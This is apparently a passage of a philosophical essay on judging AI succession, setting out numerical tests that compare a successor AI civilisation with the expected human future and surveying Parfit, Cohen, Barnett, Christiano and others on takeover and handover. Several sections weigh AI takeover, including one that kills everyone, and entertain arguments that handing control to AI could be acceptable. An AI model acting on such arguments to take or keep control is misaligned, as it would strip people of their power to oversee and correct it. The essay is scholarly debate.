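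The philosopher Julian Savulescu makes a broader claim, the Principle of Procreative Beneficence. In the version Shiller quotes, people choosing between possible children should pick the one whose life they expect to go best, or one of the best if several are tied. This principle compares the options open to the people choosing, rather than measuring each option against the best feasible future. A couple with five embryos satisfies it by choosing the best of the five, even if another couple could have had a happier child. By the same reasoning, developers should choose the best successor they could build, now or later. Shiller relies on a wider principle of his own, partly because Savulescu's concerns only the next generation, while an artificial utopia could benefit every generation after it.

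The principle is more demanding if it describes a duty than if it describes a reason. *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics* (2007) accuses Savulescu of confusing the two, and points out that good parents routinely do less for their children than they believe would be best. Savulescu and Kahane (2009), in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance*, later described the principle as "a significant moral reason". Other considerations, such as the parents' own lives, can outweigh a reason. Developers can't appeal to such considerations as easily, because a handover isn't a private decision about their own family.

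### Where the parallel fails

Parfit's suggestion applies only when the same number of people would exist either way. Human and AI civilisations could differ greatly in size, with billions of lives in one and trillions in the other. The total view and a view based only on average wellbeing could then rank them differently. Both views rank the outcomes the same way in the case of the girl who could have waited, so her case doesn't help us choose between the two views.

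Parfit also assumes that having the child won't be worse for anyone else. A successor could be much worse for the people already alive, who would then have an ordinary complaint. In *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, Conklin (2023) uses an argument against procreation to conclude that we should not create AIs whose interests are greater or more valuable than ours. Shiller draws the opposite conclusion from the comparison with parents.

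People also usually create an AI for different reasons than they have a child. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical company, OpenMind, that creates a conscious AI called Emma. Parents may love their child and want her to be happy for her own sake, but OpenMind wants Emma to be useful. It can foresee that shaping her goals will harm her over what amounts to thousands of years of thinking, mostly for other people's benefit. It may also have to create and destroy many versions of her before one turns out as intended. Even if the final Emma has an excellent life, this process could be a reason not to create her.

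Finally, parents who make a poor choice don't usually prevent anyone else from choosing better, because their child grows up among other people and shares power with them. An AI successor that controlled the future could prevent every later attempt to build something better, so waiting matters more than it does for most parents.

### Whether there is a default future

Saying that a takeover made things worse seems to require a default, a future that would have happened without it. Philosophers face the same problem when they define harm. On the counterfactual account, an event harms someone overall if they would have been better off without it. Hanna (2015) defends this account against several objections in *Harm*.

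One objection is that this account treats some failures to help as harms. Suppose Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, yet it seems odd to say that Batman has harmed him. Hanna discusses a reply by the philosopher Justin Klocksiem, who thinks whether this is a harm depends on how close Robin was to getting the clubs. Preventing a benefit that someone was about to receive looks like a harm, while not providing one that would have required special intervention looks like a failure to help. Hanna doesn't find this fully satisfactory and thinks Batman may well have harmed Robin slightly. But he agrees that much depends on what would otherwise have happened.

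Klocksiem's distinction suits AI succession. An AI that takes over and produces a mediocre future deprives humans of a superb one if they were on course for it. But if a superb future would have required an unlikely agreement between the great powers, the AI's failure to produce one looks more like a failure to help. This is a reason to count only the shortfall from the expected human future as damage done by the takeover. The counterfactual account, however, covers only harm to particular individuals. After a takeover, most of the people who would have lived in the distant human future would never exist, so counting their absence as a loss requires something like the total view.

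Another approach compares people with how they were before. *What it means for an event to harm* defends an account of harm that uses this kind of historical baseline. If an AI takeover doubled everyone's income but prevented a tenfold rise, people would be better off than before but worse off than they would have been without the takeover. People who judge AI rule by whether life is improving could therefore miss most of what they have lost.

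Sometimes there is no fact about what would have happened. Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, imagine a driver, Ruth, who plans to choose a road at the next junction by tossing a coin. One road probably leads to treasure and the other to slavery, but she dies before she gets there. It seems indeterminate whether her death deprived her of something good or spared her something terrible. The human future may be similar. Suppose it was equally likely to be worth 0.02 or 0.5, but an AI took over and produced a future worth 0.1. The takeover was either a gain of 0.08 or a loss of 0.4, and there may be no fact about which. Before the takeover, though, keeping humans in control was the better choice, because the human future was worth 0.26 on average, more than the AI's 0.1.

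A default can also matter morally. Sartorio, in *Moral inertia*, argues that ordinary morality includes some pressure not to intervene when doing so would divert a threat or benefit from one group of people to another. In one of her cases, a runaway trolley will kill one person unless you switch it to a track where it will kill a different person. She thinks it would be wrong to switch it. If she is right, we might have a duty not to make the future worse than its present course, but no duty to make it better.

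In his seventh footnote, Shiller doubts that history has a fixed course. A trolley has a present course because there is a path it would follow if we did nothing. Humanity as a whole has no comparable way of doing nothing, since human choices largely determine where it is heading. Shiller later compares an artificial population with "our present trajectory", but that comparison requires only a forecast, which doesn't have to carry moral weight.

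The blog post *Natural Agents and Status-Quo Bias* (2011) raises a similar objection. Suppose you have a habit of pulling switches, so holding back takes effort. If your habits are part of the natural course of events, moral inertia implies that you should pull the switch. But then your deliberation seems to be part of it too, so whatever you decide counts as letting things take their course. The post also asks whether bystanders should stop someone who is about to pull the switch or treat them as part of the process. If a company were about to hand over control, its rivals and the government could ask the same question.

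Moral inertia, which gives the default special moral weight, could even favour AI succession. If people are gradually giving up control because AI systems are cheaper and more capable, then succession is the default, and keeping humans in charge would require intervention. I think this is a good reason to reject moral inertia.

That is also a reason to say which policy a forecast assumes. In *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme argues that judgements of harm should focus on the alternatives relevant to the question a situation raises. For a government, the question might be whether to hand control to AI next year or keep humans in control for another fifty years under a treaty limiting AI development. For a company that can't bring about a treaty, the relevant alternative may be a rival's AI system.

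## Claims that a comparison of futures leaves out

A successor could pass all three comparisons and still come to power in a way that nobody should accept. Suppose AI systems kill everyone next year and then build a civilisation worth 0.95 on the value scale. On the total view, the killing hardly affects that score. By Bostrom's more cautious estimate, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means that more than ten trillion people never live, so eight billion deaths matter less than a delay of a thousandth of a second. Most people would conclude that the comparison leaves something out, though they might disagree about what it is.

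### What living people would otherwise get

A comparison of futures may leave out the people who are already alive. On a person-affecting view, we should judge choices by how they affect people who exist now or will exist soon, so we should compare AI succession with what those people would otherwise get. Barnett finds this view compelling, though he also has sympathy for total utilitarianism. He thinks human extinction caused by AI would be bad mainly because everyone alive would die. But unless medicine improves enormously, nearly everyone alive will die anyway, usually of ageing, so he doubts that losing everyone at once would be far worse than losing billions of people over several decades.

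This makes advanced AI a gamble for each living person, since it might kill her or cure ageing. Suppose she expects to live another 40 years, and AI has a one-in-three chance of killing her immediately. If it would otherwise raise her remaining years to 60, she breaks even, because

2/3 × 60 = 40.

Any life longer than that makes the gamble worth taking, at least if she cares only about her average number of years. Barnett points out that people already accept a lifetime risk of dying in a car of more than 1% for much smaller benefits.

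He draws on models by the economist Chad Jones, in which the justifiable risk of extinction depends on what people would gain. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, greater wealth alone can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the last, even unlimited wealth adds little and justifies a much smaller risk. Longer lives can justify a large risk in either case, because they offset early deaths directly.

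Barnett concludes that delaying AI is probably bad for living people if the risk of extinction, or something similarly bad, is below about one in three. A short pause that made AI much safer could still help them, though he doubts a pause would do so. He favours alignment work for their sake, since most humans strongly prefer not to die. Someone with this view can therefore favour fast AI development and still condemn a lethal takeover, because it would kill the people whom fast development was meant to benefit.

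Critics object that a cure for ageing is speculative. Barnett replies that an AI catastrophe is speculative too, and that both assume very powerful AI. But killing everyone may take much less ability than curing ageing, since destroying things is often easier than creating them. Doubts about how capable AI will become might therefore reduce the expected benefits more than the expected harms.

Averages also hide differences between people. At a one-in-three risk of death, a 90-year-old with four years left breaks even if AI would give her six years if she survives. A ten-year-old with 72 years left needs 108. Counting years of life also leaves out the objection that developers would be risking the lives of people who would refuse, whereas a driver chooses to get into the car.

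However, a person-affecting view gives little reason to object to a peaceful end. If everyone alive enjoyed a long and happy life, had no children and left the world to AIs, no living person would be worse off. Barnett adds that the present generation will be replaced in any case, by later humans if not by AIs. Anyone who regards the peaceful end as a terrible loss must care about something besides the people now alive.

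### Keeping humanity for its own sake

A comparison of futures could leave out the claim that humanity itself should be preserved. Barnett calls this view human species preservationism, and writes that it could justify delaying a cure for ageing by 100 years to reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, even though billions of people would die because of the delay.

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when we could replace it with something more valuable. Someone who loves a painting values that particular painting, not just the amount of beauty in it, so she wouldn't swap it for a slightly more beautiful one. She may also care about it because of its place in her own life. Cohen also thinks we should accept some things as given, instead of trying to improve everything.

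If the expected human future is worth 0.08 and a successor's 0.09, someone with Cohen's bias could reasonably keep humanity, but if the successor's is worth 0.8, the bias may be too weak to decide the matter. Cohen doesn't say how much additional value would outweigh the bias. Harry's *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007) quotes an early version of the paper in which Cohen declines to say how far we should honour this reason when it conflicts with others.

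The painting example also doesn't adequately explain the bias. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) describes Samuel Scheffler's objection that caring about particular things doesn't by itself commit anyone to preserving them. An artist might care about particular paintings, rather than the total amount of beauty in the world, and still happily destroy one of her own to make a new one that she knows will be worse.

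Another objection, from the philosopher Jacob Nebel, is especially awkward for opponents of succession. If someone had just replaced All Souls College in Oxford, where Cohen worked, with a slightly better institution, and pressing a button would bring the old one back, a conservative would surely want to press it. But the new college is now the valuable thing that exists, so a bias towards what exists favours leaving it alone. Similarly, once AIs had replaced humanity, the bias would favour keeping their civilisation over restoring ours. According to Quigley, Cohen accepts that his view has this consequence but sees it as a shortcoming.

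Quigley bases the bias on attachment instead. We become attached to things that are part of our lives, breaking an attachment is painful, and the attachment fades slowly after they are gone. He thinks some attachment is justified because people who always look for improvements may never be content. A husband who loves his wife doesn't keep looking for someone with similar but slightly better qualities, although he shouldn't put up with everything either. On this account, people who survived an AI takeover would have a reason to restore human civilisation, but it would weaken over time. If the takeover killed everyone, there might be nobody left with the attachment.

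Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, argues that some of our strongest reasons to care about humanity's future come from our wish to preserve what we already value, not from a duty to do as much good as possible. Greaves distinguishes four kinds of reason in her review of the book: many of our own activities would lose value if humanity soon died out; we love humanity; we value things that would disappear with it, such as friendship, dancing and jokes; and the value of our lives depends on later generations, as the value of theirs depends on us.

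An AI successor could satisfy some of these reasons but not others. Conscious AIs might finish our scientific research and keep telling jokes, but a person who loved humanity would still have lost what they loved.

Greaves replies that asking "why love humanity?" is not very different from asking why we should worry about future generations. She suggests that we love humanity because we recognise that future people matter, which a utilitarian already accepts. If so, love gives us no reason to prefer future humans to future AIs who matter just as much. Anyone who wants to keep humanity even when AIs would live equally well has to say that this love is justified without an impartial reason.

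Barnett calls such a preference speciesist, meaning that it discriminates by species. It rules out in advance the possibility that an AI civilisation could be as valuable as a human one, which he considers a decent reason to reject it. Shiller finds our attachment to our own species understandable, but similarly warns that such attachments also lead people to favour their own sex, race or subculture.

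One answer is that favouring your own doesn't mean thinking that others matter less. Parents put their own children first without believing that other children are less important, and they expect other parents to do the same. Cohen's bias would equally protect an established AI civilisation from being replaced by humans, so it isn't a preference for one species. But a preference isn't justified just because it comes naturally. People also have natural urges to hurt their rivals, and they work hard to suppress them. Partiality also has limits, since a father may spend his savings on his daughter's education but may not steal another child's school fees. Similarly, love of humanity might justify keeping humanity going without justifying the exploitation of digital minds to do it.

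The bias could also restrict what humans do to themselves. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, consider whether it counts against enhancing people with technology. Someone who relies on the bias to oppose AI successors may also have to oppose uploading human minds, or at least explain why uploaded people would still be the thing worth preserving.

Preserving humanity might not require much, either. Shiller, who would let a few human communities remain, argues that if a species is valuable in itself, a small number of its members is probably enough to preserve that value. Ten thousand humans living comfortably on an island maintained by AIs would keep the species alive. People who would be appalled by that future want humans to do more than survive.

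### Deciding our own future

Opponents of succession may want humans to go on making the decisions. Some defend a kind of territoriality, in which people may protect themselves and their share of the universe and pursue their goals without first proving that those goals are objectively the best. On this view, you and your descendants could keep living and holding power even if someone showed that another arrangement would be better.

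In one story, a woman is walking in a forest when a man offers to replace it with plastic plants and drones that will be greener and have more birdsong. She says she likes real plants, which grow, smell nice, shelter insects and rustle in the wind. He answers that he can build plants that do more of all those things. She can still refuse, because her list may have left out something important. People would have the same trouble listing exactly what makes love or happiness good, so a successor that gave us more of everything we described could still lose something we value.

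Critics reply that plastic makes the example too easy. A better forest might have trees as tall as redwoods with natural handholds for climbing, glowing mushrooms to light the paths at night, wolves that never attacked anyone, and no ticks. The existing forest is probably not untouched either. Less than 1% of the original forest on the east coast of the United States remains, so if the woman rejects every improvement, she may only be defending what loggers happened to leave.

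A replacement need not be worse than what it replaces, but that doesn't settle who should decide. A woman might love an improved forest and still object if someone felled the old one without asking her. Some people might one day prefer to leave their place in the world to a wise and compassionate AI instead of having children, and territoriality is no reason to stop them.

A harder problem is that everyone else could claim the same freedom. If people don't have to justify their goals, the founders of an AI company can ignore every argument against succession and carry on building. AIs could declare the whole reachable universe their territory. Humans would then keep control only while they were the strongest.

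Defenders of territoriality could avoid this by adding that nobody may seize what others already have or put their lives at serious risk without their permission. This rule would forbid a violent takeover and also restrain reckless developers. It would do much less to stop a gradual succession in which people willingly sold their property to AI systems and chose AI systems to run their institutions. It also wouldn't settle who owns galaxies that nobody has reached. Territoriality is therefore a strong argument for leaving people in control of their own lives and homes, but a weak one for giving humans the whole future.

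Bentham's Bulldog, who favours a handoff to morally reflective AIs, considers the objection that this would disenfranchise humans. He replies that keeping humans in charge could disenfranchise far more beings, because if most minds are digital, humans can keep the majority of votes only by denying votes to most of the population. He also thinks it plausible that democracy is valuable mainly because it leads to good decisions. He points out that voters already leave most decisions to representatives, that children can't vote, and that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments doctors develop.

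Unlike voters, who can remove their representatives, and children, who grow up, humans might never regain control after handing it to AI. Giving digital minds the vote also creates a new danger, because a company or government that could manufacture millions of obedient minds could use their votes to decide an election.

Humanity could lose collective control while individuals keep control of their own lives. Most people have almost no influence over their governments now. Under benevolent AI rule, they might have more freedom to choose their work, their homes and how they spend their days. Someone who mainly wants that freedom could accept a handoff to AI, while someone who wants humanity to govern itself would refuse it.

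Bentham's Bulldog tries to satisfy both with his proposed division of space, which would leave humans the solar system and a large share of other resources. He expects the deal to appeal to people because most care mainly about what happens on or near Earth. Distant galaxies also take a very long time to reach, so people with little interest in the far future would lose little they want by giving them up.

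The deal works less well for people who care about what happens elsewhere. If one galaxy is full of factory farms, filling another with vegans doesn't compensate someone who objects to the farms. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that most people might be horrified if the best use of distant space turned out to be enormous numbers of lives barely worth living. The deal would also be hard to enforce. AIs that controlled nearly everything else could take the solar system whenever they liked, so humans would keep it only as long as the AIs chose to honour the agreement.

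### Costs or limits

We could try to include all these claims in the comparison by subtracting value for each one. Suppose the expected human future is worth 0.08, a successor's future is worth 0.10, and we subtract 0.03 for the loss of human control. The successor's score falls to 0.07, so it fails. A successor worth 0.12 would pass, at 0.09. But if people have a right to refuse a successor, that right limits what anyone may do, and forcing one on them is wrong whether it is worth 0.12 or 0.95.

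The loss of attachments and history is fairly easy to count against a future. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that people who judge acts by their results can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. An ancient college may then be more valuable than a modern one with better rooms, so keeping it would be the best result. But we may still seem to have more reason to preserve historic things than to promote the same kind of value elsewhere. If burning one medieval library would save two others, adding up historical value favours burning it, but many people would hesitate.

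People's refusal to be replaced is hard to treat as just another loss. Shiller rules out forcing replacement on people who don't want it, but his principle that we should benefit later generations can't support that limit, because it calls for sacrifices whenever they are comparatively small. If a successor would fill billions of galaxies with happy beings, almost any loss to eight billion humans is small by comparison. The protection has to come from his separate rule against force and from the right to reproductive autonomy that he says people may have. If enough people used that right to keep having children, humanity would not die out, however much better the artificial beings' lives would be.

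Bentham's Bulldog accepts that disenfranchising people counts against a handoff, but thinks the benefits would outweigh it. Using Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, he argues that at least billions of beings would gain for each person who lost a say. He compares this to taking away one person's vote to prevent a war that would wipe out a continent. But such a war would be a rare emergency, while the number of future beings who could be affected is always enormous, so a right that gave way whenever billions of them stood to gain would give way all the time. The same calculation would also favour a forced takeover by well-meaning AIs, so it can't explain why a handoff should be voluntary.

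Respecting the limit would often sacrifice very little value. If value grows in proportion to the resources used well, leaving humans one star system out of some 10²² gives up 1/10²² of the total, so even a strict total utilitarian should hardly mind. Reserving every star system for human control could sacrifice far more if AIs would use most of them better, and people have a weaker claim to systems where nobody lives yet.

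These limits apply to what people and AIs may do, so they hold whichever baseline we use, but they don't change how good a future is. The civilisation worth 0.95 that began by killing everyone would still be worth 0.95, and the killing would still be wrong. The limits also apply only when there is someone to wrong, and an AI civilisation that began after the unstoppable asteroid had killed everyone would displace nobody.

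If a handover happens while humans are alive, somebody has to decide whose agreement is enough. Eight billion people will never all agree, and requiring them to would let one person block a change that everyone else wanted. A majority vote seems fair for most political decisions partly because the losers can win next time. After an irreversible handover there might be no later vote, which is a reason to require much more than a bare majority and to leave those who voted against it a place where they can govern themselves.

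## Working out a verdict with numbers

To turn the three comparisons into tests, we need three estimates on the value scale. Let *s* be the expected value of the successor's future, *h* the expected value of the human future if humans survive, and *p* the chance that humans die out while still in charge. The successor passes the comparison with

- an empty universe if *s* > 0,
- the expected human future if *s* > (1 − *p*)*h*,
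- the best feasible future if *s* reaches 0.5, or 0.9 on the stricter standard.

The factor 1 − *p* appears in the middle test because extinction counts as 0.

If for now we treat every failure to survive as extinction, MacAskill's illustrative figures give *p* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.1, so the successor has to beat 0.08.

Now take a successor with a 90% chance of being worthless, perhaps because its members would feel nothing, and a 10% chance of scoring 0.5. Its expected value is

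0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

This is better than an empty universe, but worse than the expected human future and far below 0.5. If the chance of worthlessness is *w*, then *s* = 0.5(1 − *w*), which exceeds the expected human future's value of 0.08 when *w* is below 84%. The 84% threshold is more useful than the verdict itself because people can agree on the comparison without agreeing on *w*. If one person puts *w* at 30% and another at 70%, the successor beats the expected human future on either estimate.

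An average can mislead when a successor is compared with the best feasible future. A successor with a 60% chance of scoring 0.9 and a 40% chance of scoring 0 has an expected value of 0.54, so it passes a threshold of 0.5 despite a large risk of achieving nothing. A successor certain to score 0.45 fails. Anyone who cares about getting a mostly-great future should therefore state the chance of one as well as *s*. That chance is 60% for the first successor and zero for the second.

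### Changing the inputs

On the guesses of Bentham's Bulldog, *h* is below 0.01, so the threshold is below 0.008 and our successor passes easily. It would pass at 0.008 even with a 98% chance of being worthless. But he also guesses that a civilisation pursuing a fair compromise between moral views achieves less than a tenth of what is possible. If a compromise is the best our successor would manage, its good outcome is worth at most 0.1 instead of 0.5, and *s* is at most

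0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01,

which is barely above the threshold.

If *h* is negative, the order of the tests changes. With *h* at −0.05, the expected human future is worth 0.8 × (−0.05) = −0.04. A successor worth −0.02 is better than the expected human future but worse than an empty universe. A higher chance of human extinction also raises the expected value of the human future. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which sets out a simple model of the future's expected value, explicitly assumes that the surviving future has positive value, so that preventing extinction does good.

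The zero may also need adjusting, because other civilisations could use the space if ours disappeared. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would develop a civilisation if only humans died out, and about an even chance that aliens would settle our region if no intelligent life from Earth did. If we take even odds for both and treat them as independent, somebody uses the space 75% of the time. If their civilisation would be worth 0.1, the future after human extinction is worth

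0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075.

Our successor, at 0.05, now fails even the easiest comparison, assuming it would keep everyone else out. The middle threshold rises much less, to 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.075 = 0.095, because the correction applies only to the 20% of cases in which humans die out.

A better successor might become available later, or people might learn more about this one. Imagine an experiment that could reveal for certain whether the successor was worthless. People would hand over if it was not, and otherwise stay in charge and get a future worth 0.08 on average. With the experiment, the expected value is

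0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.122,

compared with 0.05 for handing over now and 0.08 for never handing over. So a successor that fails the middle test today can still be worth investigating. The experiment doesn't have to be perfect, either. If it always recognised a good successor, relying on it would still be better than never handing over, as long as it wrongly approved fewer than about 58% of worthless ones.

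### Handing over to a simulated civilisation

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a similar test. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI, meaning one that tries to do what its operators want. Aligned AI would leave humans in control, so this is the middle test with *p* = 0.1. If *h* is the value of the future with aligned AI, the successor needs

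*s* > 0.9*h*.

If *h* is 0.1, that means more than 0.09. If aligned AI would help people do much better and *h* were 0.5, it would mean more than 0.45.

A typical unaligned AI falls well short of this on Christiano's estimate. Forced to guess, he said unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms might recover about 25% of the expected value lost by failing to align them, though more thought might move the figure to zero or above 90%. At 25%, *s* is 0.25*h*, and handing over makes sense only if the alternative carries more than a 75% chance of extinction. But an average of 25% could mean that a quarter of unaligned AIs are as good as aligned ones and the rest are worthless. In that case, anyone who could identify the good quarter could choose a successor worth the full *h*. Christiano thought that which AIs make good successors might be the most valuable question in moral philosophy.

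Christiano's example of a good successor is a simulated civilisation. Developers would simulate a planet like Earth, restarting until evolution produced an intelligent civilisation. When it was slightly less mature than ours, they would show it the real world and hand over control. Christiano considered the plan wildly impractical, but used it to argue that an AI nobody had aligned could still deserve the universe, since these beings would have come about much as we did. If every civilisation in our position did this, each would give up its own world and gain another from inside somebody else's simulation, and all would avoid the 10% risk of extinction.

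Suppose the simulated beings would use the universe exactly as well as we would. They pass if their own chance of dying out is below 10%. Christiano expected them to be safer than us, because minds running on computers could survive an ecological collapse and wouldn't think much more slowly than any AI they built. If their risk is 5%, then *s* is 0.95*h* multiplied by how good their surviving future is compared with ours, and that ratio has to be above

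0.9 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.947.

Christiano suspected that the value of a civilisation doesn't depend on small details, such as whether its planets are 10% smaller. That seems right about planets, but the test allows a shortfall of only about 5%, and aliens' views of what makes a life good could easily differ from ours by more than that.

He also saw that selfish civilisations could accept a new world without ever giving one up. His solution was to test the simulated beings first, and to hand over only if they would themselves hand over to a kind civilisation rather than risk extinction. The test would need to be very accurate if few civilisations were like this. Imagine 1,000 simulated civilisations of which 100 are kind, and a test that passes all the kind ones and 5% of the other 900. It passes 145, and 45 of them are not kind. If the kind ones would do as well as humans and the others half as well,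 with no further risk of extinction for either, the average is

(100 × 1 + 45 × 0.5) ÷ 145 ≈ 0.845,

so *s* is about 0.845*h* and the handover fails. It passes only if the test wrongly approves fewer than about 3% of the others. One critic thought that predicting how aliens would behave might be as hard as aligning an AI in the first place. Christiano answered that developers who could rerun evolution could also afford to watch many individuals and groups make similar decisions.

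Christiano also argued that we might be inside such a simulation ourselves, with somebody outside deciding whether we are kind enough to release. Our willingness to hand over to a successor could then get us out. That benefit wouldn't depend on what the successor did with the stars, so a calculation would have to add it separately from *s*. He still strongly preferred aligned AI, even to a successor that was probably good, because aligned AI would let people keep thinking before they did anything irreversible.

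### A rough model of who decides

A draft forum post, *balancing safety and waste*, describes a back-of-the-envelope spreadsheet for judging efforts to steer AI. It has four inputs:

- how morally aligned the goals of a superintelligence would be,
- how morally aligned future human goals would be,
- how much a superintelligence would increase or reduce human agency, which the post defines as the proportion of decisions based on someone's expressed preferences,
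- how much a particular intervention would change the other three.

The spreadsheet compares a world where superintelligence arrives suddenly with one where AI safety research booms and one where AI governance achieves one of its possible goals.

The inputs about goals play roughly the roles of *s* and *h*. The one about agency has no counterpart in the three tests, which assume that either humans or AIs are in charge. A simple way to include it would be to weight each side's value by its share of the decisions. If AIs made 70% of decisions and humans 30%, our running figures, with humans certain to survive, would give

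0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.065.

This sum is weak because decisions differ so much in importance. Humans who kept 30% of all decisions, but only decisions about life on Earth, would have almost no influence over a civilisation that filled billions of galaxies.

The post's author guesses that the future will be better than today whether or not AI safety efforts succeed, but thinks a good future is much more likely if people deliberately shape the goals of a superintelligence. On the author's figures, being too cautious seems to waste little of humanity's future. If humans stayed on Earth, they might last another 500 million years. Even if they took a hundred times as long to abandon a mistaken ban on AI as they took to move on from the slavery and witch trials of the 17th century, the delay would use up only 0.006% of that time.

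This calculation measures the time lost but leaves out the danger of waiting. A delay of 0.006% is about 30,000 years. If the chance of extinction were one in 10,000 each year, humans would have only about a 5% chance of lasting that long. If a civilisation could reduce the yearly risk to one in 100 million, its chance of going extinct during the delay would be only about 0.03%.

### Counting each risk once

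The simplest way to count extinction twice is to start with an estimate that already includes it. The expected human future in our main case is worth 0.08. Someone who mistakes this for *h* and multiplies by 0.8 again gets 0.064 and would wrongly approve a successor worth 0.07.

A less obvious mistake is to forget that the 20% from MacAskill also covers AI takeovers. If 12 of the 20 percentage points are AI takeovers and only 8 are extinctions under human rule, humans keep control in 88% of cases and survive in 80 of those 88. The expected human future is then

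80/88 × 0.1 ≈ 0.091,

so a successor worth 0.085 fails, although it would have passed at 0.08. A government that is considering a handover may still need to include the takeovers, since refusing one AI system doesn't stop another from seizing power. In that case it should give them whatever value it thinks they would have. If a takeover would be worth 0.02, refusing the handover leads to

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.12 × 0.02 = 0.0824.

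Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a reason to estimate the two risks separately. A takeover might leave humans alive, but it would still disempower them and probably make the long-run future much less good.

The estimates of *p* and *h* also have to fit together. Forethought imagines that our world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a surviving future worth 0.19, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a surviving future worth 0.01. The average risk is 20% and the average value is 0.1, which seems to give 0.08 again. But well-run worlds survive more often, so the true figure is

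0.5 × 0.98 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.62 × 0.01 ≈ 0.096.

The value of *h* that belongs in the test is the average over worlds that survive, which is about 0.12 here.

Risks after 2100 can change the verdict. Forethought's model covers survival until 2100 and assumes that the chance of surviving after that is the same whatever we do, so that chance cancels out when we compare, say, two ways of spending money on safety. It doesn't cancel when we compare humans with a successor that might be much harder to destroy. Suppose humans who reach 2100 have a 50% chance of lasting through the centuries after it, while the successor has a 90% chance, and neither of our earlier figures included these risks. The human future falls to 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 and the successor's to 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so the successor now has the higher figure.

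### Giving a takeover zero by assumption

Many arguments about AI risk fix the value of *s* before any calculation. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the standard argument, including the premise that the outcomes such AI systems want will probably be "about as bad as an empty universe by human lights". The premise could be true, and the argument includes reasons for it, such as the fragility of value. But if *s* is 0, the successor fails all three tests whenever *h* is positive and humans might survive. Anyone using the tests to decide whether succession could be acceptable therefore has to justify setting *s* to 0.

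Forethought accepts that, on many views, a misaligned takeover is very unlikely to be worth exactly 0. It therefore counts a future as near zero if its value is within 0.001 of 0 in either direction. Rounding 0.001 down to 0 doesn't change the verdict when the threshold is 0.08. But if the human future were worth only 0.001 and had an 80% chance of happening, the threshold would be 0.0008, and a takeover worth 0.001 would pass unless its value were rounded to 0.

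### How much precision the inputs allow

Nobody can measure *h* or *s*, but Forethought gives three pairs of estimates to show the range it considers reasonable. If we again treat every failure to survive as extinction, the three pairs give very different thresholds for our successor worth 0.05.

| Chance of survival | Value if humans survive | Threshold | Successor worth 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
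| 65% | 0.5 | 0.325 | fails by a wide margin |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.0475 | barely passes |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0099 | passes easily |

The highest threshold is about 33 times the lowest, so a verdict that depends on the difference between 0.05 and 0.0475 deserves little confidence. Someone who thinks the three rows equally likely should average the thresholds rather than count how many the successor meets. The average is about 0.127, so the successor fails even though it passes in two of the three rows. The optimistic row dominates the average because much more is at stake if humans would do well.

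Even this average assumes that the successor is worth 0.05 in every row. People who are optimistic about humans because they think good futures are easy to reach should usually raise their estimate of the successor too, but those who are optimistic because they trust human nature in particular have no reason to raise it.

### Comparing moral theories

All these calculations use a single moral view. Every view's value scale runs from 0 to 1, but a gain of 0.1 on one view may not be as important as a gain of 0.1 on another. Similarly, two schools can both grade from 0 to 100, but an 80 at one may not mean the same as an 80 at the other.

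Imagine a successor that would reliably look after a modest, happy civilisation and leave most of space unused. On a view where value keeps growing with the resources used well, it might be worth 0.02, compared with 0.08 for the expected human future. On a view where value levels off early, it might be worth 0.8, compared with 0.6. Someone who gives each view a 50% chance of being right, and treats the two scales as equal, gets

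0.5 × (0.02 − 0.08) + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.07

in favour of the successor. If the distance from extinction to the best feasible future matters more than about 3.3 times as much on the view where value keeps growing, the verdict flips.

One way to find the right ratio is to choose something that both views might value equally. Common-sense utopia, which scored 0.0001 on one kind of view and 0.8 on the other, is a possible candidate. If it is equally good on both views, the whole scale on the first is

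0.8 ÷ 0.0001 = 8,000

times as large as on the second. The successor's shortfall of 0.06 then counts as 480 on the smaller scale, against a gain of 0.2, and keeping humans in charge wins overwhelmingly.

It would still win if the person gave the first view only a 1% chance of being right, since 0.01 × 480 = 4.8 is far more than 0.99 × 0.2 ≈ 0.2. Many people would object to basing the decision on a theory they think is almost certainly wrong. Treating the scales as equal avoids this, but then a person would, absurdly, trust a view less because astronomers had discovered more galaxies. Neither method is good enough to rely on alone. If a successor beats the expected human future on every moral view a person takes seriously, the ratio doesn't matter. Otherwise, it's more honest to give the verdict on each view and the ratio at which the combined verdict would change.

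## How to tell which comparison an author is using

Many authors call AI succession acceptable, or a disaster, without saying what they are comparing it with. Four questions usually reveal the comparison.

1. Which outcome does the author count as worth nothing?
2. Would the author's verdict change if we expected humans to do worse?
3. Would it change if someone could build a better successor?
4. When the author talks about loss, does that mean having less than we would have had, or less than we could have had?

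A useful first test is how much the author's verdict depends on what humans are likely to do. Suppose we learned that humans would probably torment digital minds for a million years. An author who compares a successor with the expected human future would have to judge the successor more favorably. The news wouldn't affect a comparison with an empty universe, which is equally empty whatever humans would have done, or with the best feasible future, as long as humans could still achieve it.

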